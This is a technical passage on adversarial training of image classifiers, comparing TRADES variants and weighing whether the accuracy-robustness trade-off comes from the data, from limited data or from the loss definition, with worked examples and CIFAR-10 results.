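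Improved KL has a clear lead only with AugMix, where the main difference is that its results vary less between seeds. The standard deviation of robust accuracy across seeds was 0.10 points for improved KL, 2.98 for TRADES with weight perturbation, and 7.76 for plain TRADES. The lead may therefore reflect poor individual TRADES runs more than a better typical result. Averaged over natural and AutoAttack accuracy and over four kinds of augmentation, TRADES with weight perturbation scores 70.29% and improved KL 69.90%.

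These figures give little reason to expect a gain on CIFAR-10, but they don't refute the larger gain on CIFAR-100, where the loss has many more pairs of classes to weight.

Sournac and colleagues also propose their own loss, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT). The network outputs a nonnegative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the sum of the results gives the probabilities, and a large sum means high confidence. The natural term is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on evidence for wrong classes, and the robustness term applies improved KL to log(evidence + 1) for each class.

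With basic augmentation, EV-AT reached 88.16% natural and 55.38% robust accuracy. Its natural accuracy was 3.3 points higher than that of TRADES with weight perturbation, and its robust accuracy was 0.5 points lower. With Cutout, EV-AT was 2.0 points higher in natural accuracy and 0.1 points higher in robust accuracy. These are the largest gains in the comparison, although they come from the group that designed the method.

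In tests with AugMix, removing weight perturbation lowered the mean of natural and robust accuracy by 3.1 points. Replacing the evidence-based natural term with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 2.0 points. Changing the distance between predictions from improved KL to plain KL had the smallest effect of the three, lowering the mean by 0.9 points.

### Costs and choosing a version

An efficient TRADES training step takes 25 forward and backward passes, so most of these changes add relatively little compute. The counts below again assume ten attack steps.

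| Version | Change in passes per batch | Added settings | Uses the true label outside the natural term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | −1 | None | Yes |
| ARoW | About 0 | None in the formula above | Yes |
| Helper-based | +3, plus training an ordinary network | γ | No |
| Fisher-Rao | 0 | None, but λ has a different scale from β | No |
| Generalised KL | 0 | α and γ | Yes, for the class averages |
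| Bridged, one midpoint | +1 | Number of midpoints | Yes, in the search |

RegMix is not in the table because it modifies a different training method, to which it adds as many as three weights. Tuning takes more compute than the passes, since trying three values each of α, β and γ for generalised KL takes 27 full training runs, compared with three for β alone. The last column matters when many images have no labels, because a "yes" means the method needs pseudo-labels even for its robustness term.

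At the usual budget of 8/255, plain TRADES is the better choice when extra images are plentiful, because the advantage of the Fisher-Rao, bridged and generalised KL losses over it then shrinks to about half a point or less. It is also the better starting point for CIFAR-10 at this budget, because a higher weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation each add two to three points of robust accuracy, more than any of the new distances reliably adds.

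Generalised KL is worth testing on datasets with many classes and no extra images, bridged training at perturbation budgets well above 8/255, and EV-AT when natural accuracy matters most. The baseline should be TRADES with the same weight decay, weight perturbation and search. It should be run at two or three values of β, because several of these methods also change the effective strength of the penalty.

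## Whether the trade-off comes from the data or from the loss

Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks have so far been less accurate on natural images than ordinary networks, even when trained with millions of extra images. Researchers disagree about why. If the trade-off is inherent in the data, β at best selects among the best combinations of natural accuracy and robustness that any training method can reach. If the cause is too few images, too small a network or a poorly chosen loss, better training could recover some of the natural accuracy lost at a high β.

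### Data that force a choice

The striped example showed that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, give a second example that looks more like an ordinary learning problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each data point has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise.
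- Each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

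An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 moves the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, which leaves this classifier with 0.13% accuracy. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both advantages. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so in 95% of cases the strong feature indicates the true class and the weak ones indicate the wrong class. On natural data, the two disagree in only the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A classifier that classifies a disagreement correctly under attack will therefore misclassify the same disagreement on natural data, and such disagreements are 19 times as common under attack. A stricter limit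 applies to the remaining cases, so overall robust accuracy is at most 19 times the natural error. It can't exceed 19% at 99% natural accuracy, or 76% at 96%.

More data doesn't help, because the limit applies to every classifier. The strong-feature classifier is more accurate overall once the attacker alters more than 5% of inputs. If training could directly minimise natural error plus β times boundary error, it would switch from the weak features to the strong one at β = 0.05.

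The conflict depends on the perturbation size ε. At ε = 0.015, the attacker can move the mean only to 0.015y, and the averaging classifier keeps 93.3% robust accuracy. So the example describes real images only if they contain many weak features that are useful together and that an 8/255 change can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence for this with linear classifiers on MNIST, where using more of the weakly correlated pixels raised natural accuracy and lowered robustness.

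### Distances between classes

If images of different classes are far apart, the attacker can't turn one into another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances, defined as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on four datasets, including a subset of ImageNet classes.

| | ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | First distance divided by ε |
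|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance is more than 2ε, so the regions an attacker can reach from two different classes never overlap.

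Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier with perfect natural and robust accuracy exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and the attack budget is below r. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. On CIFAR-10, the separation of 0.212 equals 54 brightness levels, so a cat image is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 54 from every other class. An attack of 8 levels changes each distance by at most 8, which leaves the image within 8 levels of the cats and at least 46 from every other class, so the classifier still picks cat. Any attack below 27 levels, half the separation, fails for the same reason.

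They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They respond to Tsipras and colleagues that the Gaussian example lacks this separation because its noise can take any value.

However, the Gaussian example would pass the same test. In a sample of 60,000 points, two points with opposite labels differ by independent noise in each of 10,000 features, and in at least one feature the difference is almost always large. The smallest distance between the classes would be more than 4, or about 70 times ε, even though no classifier for this distribution is both accurate and robust. Large distances in a sample therefore can't rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, but they expect both to be high on these test sets.

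Their training experiments provide a different kind of evidence. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under PGD-10.

| | Natural accuracy: training, test | Robust accuracy: training, test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0%, 93.8% | 0%, 0% |
| PGD training | 99.8%, 83.5% | 93.5%, 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 99.8%, 85.0% | 88.3%, 43.7% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 99.8%, 85.6% | 94.3%, 46.6% |
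| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9%, 84.5% | 91.2%, 48.6% |

The robust networks classify natural training images almost as well as the ordinary network does but lose accuracy on new images, so the immediate problem is generalisation. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10 at β = 6, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and natural accuracy by 0.2 points. On SVHN at β = 3, it raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and natural accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%.

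These gains show that the networks had not reached the limit of what the data allow, but not where that limit is, because TRADES can also fit random labels, for which no classifier generalises. On CIFAR-10, the best TRADES network with dropout was still seven points less accurate on natural images than the ordinary network.

### Existence and learnability

The classifier in the existence proof needs the distance from an image to every possible cat image, which a network has to approximate from examples. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) reply to Yang and colleagues by asking how large such a network must be. For N separated training images with d values each, a network with roughly Nd weights can classify all of them robustly. For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 154 million, which is within the range of networks in use, although the bound also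 contains constants and logarithmic factors.

Robust accuracy is much harder to achieve on new images. For some separated distributions, the network's size must be exponential in d to reach a low robust error. This is true even for arbitrarily small perturbation budgets, and for some distributions that a linear boundary separates, where natural accuracy is easy to achieve. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required size is exponential in k instead.

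Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe how a network of moderate size can instead behave like an ordinary accurate classifier everywhere except within ε of a training image, where it outputs that image's memorised label. This network has low natural error and no robust errors on the training set, but it remains vulnerable to attacks on new images. Memorising the labels takes only about Nd extra weights. They also prove that adversarial training of a two-layer network on simplified, structured data leads to this kind of solution.

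This resembles the CIFAR-10 table, where robust accuracy is more than 40 points higher on training images than on test images. But both papers' proofs that exponential size is necessary cover only the worst distributions, and real images may be easier. The memorising network also keeps its natural accuracy, so it explains the low robust accuracy on new images but not the drop of about ten points in natural accuracy.

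### How far the best boundary has to move

The most robust classifier may differ only slightly from the most accurate one. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider two classes and allow any decision boundary. They assume that the two class densities vary smoothly near the boundary of the Bayes classifier and that one class becomes clearly more likely away from it. Under these assumptions, the boundary that minimises robust error lies within a constant times √ε of the Bayes boundary, or within a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

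The effect on natural error is even smaller. Near the boundary the two classes are almost equally likely, so picking the less likely one adds little error. Under these assumptions, moving a smooth boundary by a distance proportional to ε raises natural error only in proportion to ε².

An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was proportional to ε<sup>1/(d+2)</sup>. This factor is 0.999 for CIFAR-10, which makes the bound useless there. The new rates don't depend on the dimension, but the constant does. For a smooth boundary, the constant grows in proportion to d, and d × ε is 3,072 × 0.031, or about 95, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore informative for CIFAR-10 only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01. With finite data, the theorem requires at least ε<sup>−1.5d</sup> samples, which is more than 10<sup>6,900</sup> for CIFAR-10. The theorem shows that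 a small perturbation budget can't cause a large inherent conflict on a fixed, well-behaved distribution, but it doesn't establish that 8/255 is small enough for photographs.

The conflict does not always disappear either. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that classify a new point using labelled examples in their input. For a family of Gaussian data, adversarial training with any positive ε leaves their natural error a fixed amount above its minimum, even with unlimited data, except in one special case. This is compatible with Morris and colleagues' result, because the amount depends on ε and can be small.

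### Too few training images

Training on perturbed data can raise natural error even when one classifier is perfectly accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* with a three-input problem. The target is an exact weighted sum of the inputs, and the learner chooses, among the weights that fit its data, those with the smallest sum of squares.

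Suppose the first two true weights are 1 and 0.1, and the only training point is (0, 0, 1). It determines the third weight and leaves the other two at zero. Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1.1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1.1, and the smallest solution makes both 0.55. If the average square in the test data is 1 for the first input and 20 for the second, the mistake in the second weight adds a lot to the test error.

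| | First weight | Second weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training point | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| With the extra point | 0.55 | 0.55 | 4.25 |
| With the extra point, staying close to the first solution on typical inputs | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| True weights | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The extra point is correct, yet it more than triples the error. In general, with true weights θ₁ and θ₂ (both positive) and average squares λ₁ and λ₂, the extra point raises the error exactly when

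$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

One more point, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all the weights and bring the error to zero. The harm therefore comes from too little data and the learner's preference for small weights.

The third row of the table follows the idea behind robust self-training. Among all solutions that fit the labelled data and stay stable under perturbation, this method chooses the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of ordinary training. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that when the data are exactly linear and unlabelled inputs are unlimited, this solution has no more natural error than ordinary training and its robust error equals its natural error, so the trade-off disappears in this setting.

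On CIFAR-10 it only shrinks. They used the 500,000 unlabelled images of Carmon and colleagues and tested with PGD-20.

| | Natural, robust | With unlabelled images: natural, robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2%, 0.8% | 96.4%, 0.3% |
| PGD training | 87.3%, 45.8% | 91.8%, 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0%, 55.4% | 89.7%, 63.1% |

Compared with an ordinary network trained on the same images, TRADES loses 11.2 points of natural accuracy without the unlabelled images and 6.7 with them. (The first figure is 10.3 if we use the natural accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report.) A shortage of images therefore explains a large part of the drop. The rest could come from still having too few images, since the larger generated datasets later reduced it further, or from one of the other causes.

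The trade-off also depends on the kind of perturbation. Training against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts raised natural accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and adding unlabelled images raised it to 95.8%. So robustness doesn't have to reduce natural accuracy when the perturbations resemble the variation in ordinary photographs.

The two camps also disagree about what happens as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the natural accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped natural accuracy when data were scarce, especially on MNIST, and hurt it when data were plentiful. Both patterns can be parts of one curve, because a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, predicts that under a weak attack the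 gap first grows and then shrinks to zero as data increase. The analysis also predicts that the gap persists if the attack is strong enough to change the true answer.

Raghunathan and colleagues also argue that the trade-off must vanish with enough data, because people are both accurate and robust. But the viewers in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study would have scored only about 90% under attack, which suggests that people are not fully robust at 8/255.

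### A definition that penalises the true probabilities

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the usual definition of robust error. Write p<sub>d</sub>(x) for the true class probabilities of an image and p<sub>θ</sub>(x) for the network's. PGD adversarial training then amounts to minimising

$$R_{\text{Madry}}=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

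The TRADES loss penalises a network for giving any perturbed image different probabilities from the original. If the true probabilities vary within the perturbation budget, a network that reproduces them exactly doesn't minimise this loss.

Their conference slides give a one-dimensional example. Class 0 has probability 5/6 and follows a Gaussian with mean −1 and variance 4. Class 1 has probability 1/6 and follows a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. The attacker can move x by 1. The true probability of class 1 is 5% at x = −1, 22% at 0 and 40% at 1, and it never exceeds 44%, so the best prediction is class 0 everywhere and no attack can change it. Yet a model that outputs the true probabilities has a loss of 0.16 at x = 0, because the attacker can move x to −1, where the probabilities are different. Training can lower this loss by raising the model's probability of class 1 at −1 from the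 correct 5% towards 22%.

The TRADES penalty has the same fault. It is also 0.16 at x = 0 when the network outputs the true probabilities, and it falls if the network makes its probabilities more uniform. A tiny step in that direction barely changes the cross-entropy, which is at its minimum at the true probabilities. So for any β above zero, the TRADES optimum differs from the true probabilities.

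Pang, Lin and colleagues propose comparing the two sets of probabilities at the same perturbed point:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

They call this the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. It is zero if the network reproduces the true probabilities. Minimising it directly requires knowing how the true probabilities change with the pixels, and their estimates of this were too noisy to use.

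They therefore replace KL divergence with a distance D that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from p<sub>d</sub>(x′) to p<sub>θ</sub>(x′) by way of p<sub>d</sub>(x) gives the upper bound in

$$\big|R^D_{\text{Madry}}-C\big|\le R^D_{\text{SCORE}}\le R^D_{\text{Madry}}+C,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}D\big(p_d(x),p_d(x')\big)$$

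The constant C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. At first, lowering the ordinary robust loss lowers the upper bound on SCORE. Once the loss falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower bound, and the network's predictions become smoother than the true probabilities. In the one-dimensional example with Euclidean distance, C is about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the training loss reached that value. Pang, Lin and colleagues suggest that this explains robust overfitting, but they do not call the explanation conclusive.

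If every image has one certain label and the classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues believe, the true probabilities don't change within the budget. C is then zero and the two definitions agree. This explanation of the trade-off therefore applies only to ambiguous images, and the argument from separation relies on the assumption that such images are rare.

An earlier paper, *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), also objects to the definition, but because it uses the same budget for all data. The paper proposes a loss that adapts the budget at each point to the distance between the classes around it. In the striped example, a smaller budget would remove the conflict, but someone would still have to decide how much robustness the application needs.

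### How TRADES relates to PGD training

With a distance D in place of KL and cross-entropy, the TRADES loss is D(p<sub>d</sub>(x), p<sub>θ</sub>(x)) plus β times the largest D(p<sub>θ</sub>(x), p<sub>θ</sub>(x′)). Pang, Lin and colleagues prove that for β ≥ 1,

$$R^D_{\text{Madry}}\le R^D_{\text{TRADES}}\le(1+2\beta)\,R^D_{\text{Madry}}$$

The left inequality is the triangle inequality, since the path from the true probabilities to the perturbed prediction through the natural prediction can't be shorter than the direct one. For the right inequality, the distance between the two predictions is at most the sum of their distances from the true probabilities. The middle expression is therefore at most (1 + β) times the natural prediction's distance plus β times the perturbed prediction's distance, and neither distance exceeds the worst case.

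So if either loss reaches zero, the other does too. But trained networks don't reach zero loss on new images, and at β = 6 the upper limit is 13 times the lower one. Different networks can therefore minimize the two losses, so the choice of β still matters despite the theorem.

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the left inequality can fail, as it does in the earlier worked example, where the TRADES loss at β = 1 is lower than the PGD loss. The right inequality can also fail, because KL grows without limit as the predicted probability of a class that had 10% before the perturbation falls toward zero, even if the true class remains likely.

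### Squared error in place of KL

Plain distances train poorly. With PGD training on a ResNet-18, Euclidean distance gave at most 78.5% natural accuracy, compared with 83.2% for KL. Pang, Lin and colleagues therefore use the squared error, the sum of squared differences between the probabilities. Like KL, squared error isn't a distance, so the inequality between PGD training and TRADES doesn't apply to it. However, a second theorem connects it to SCORE, using the square root of the training loss instead of the loss itself.

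They trained each version five times on CIFAR-10 at β = 6. Clipping here means a limit on the loss at each training step.

| ResNet-18 | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| PGD training, squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| TRADES, KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |
| TRADES, squared error with clipping | 83.75% | 49.57% |

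Replacing KL with squared error in TRADES raises natural accuracy by two points. Robust accuracy rises by 0.3 points, which is about as large as the spread between runs. The starting learning rate also differed, at 0.05 for squared error and 0.1 for KL.

With one million generated images and a WRN-28-10, they also varied β.

| β, squared error | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
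| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |
| 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| 5 | 87.19% | 61.05% |
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |

Robust accuracy peaks at β = 4, and raising β to 6 lowers both natural and robust accuracy. A comparable network by Rebuffi and colleagues had 85.97% natural and 60.73% robust accuracy. The squared-error network at β = 6 is only slightly better, so most of the improvement came from lowering β. Pang, Lin and colleagues didn't repeat the sweep with KL, which might also benefit from a lower β when extra images are available.

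These gains fit the view that KL imposes too much smoothness, but they don't prove it, because squared error also changes which images have the largest gradients. The trade-off also remains, since natural accuracy still falls by 1.4 points between β = 2 and β = 4 while robust accuracy rises by 1.0. Pang, Lin and colleagues accept this and attribute it to limited data, since their definition reconciles accuracy and robustness only on the full distribution.

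*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that surrogate losses void the guarantees of adversarial training and lead to weak attacks. It replaces the usual search with BETA, an attack that looks for the perturbation giving a wrong class the largest lead over the correct one. Training with BETA eliminated robust overfitting, but with early stopping it performed about as well as ordinary PGD training. A poor surrogate in the search therefore seems to explain robust overfitting better than the trade-off.

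### Consequences for β

If the data make the trade-off unavoidable, the right β depends only on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, as in the attack-share calculation. If images are scarce, it is better to add data before choosing β, because the best value can change. If the definition causes the trade-off, a high β makes the probabilities too uniform. That is a reason to try a lower β or squared error, especially when the network's confidence matters as well as its predicted class.

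Accuracy on the training images helps tell these cases apart. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Raising β from 1 to 6 changed them as follows.

| | Natural training accuracy | Natural test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 99.81% → 97.50% | 99.26% → 97.54% | 96.60% → 93.68% |
| Larger network | 99.96% → 99.61% | 99.58% → 99.59% | 98.10% → 98.73% |

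The smaller network got worse on both training and test images, so more data would have helped it little. The larger one became more robust without losing natural accuracy, so the data did not force the trade-off. When natural training accuracy falls as β rises, a larger network is the first thing to try.

When training accuracy stays high and only test accuracy falls, as on CIFAR-10, one can test whether more data would help by training at β = 1 and β = 6 on half of the images and again on all of them. If the drop in natural accuracy from β = 1 to β = 6 is smaller with the full dataset, more images should reduce it further. If it isn't smaller, it makes sense to choose β as if the drop were permanent, although a much larger dataset might still reduce it.
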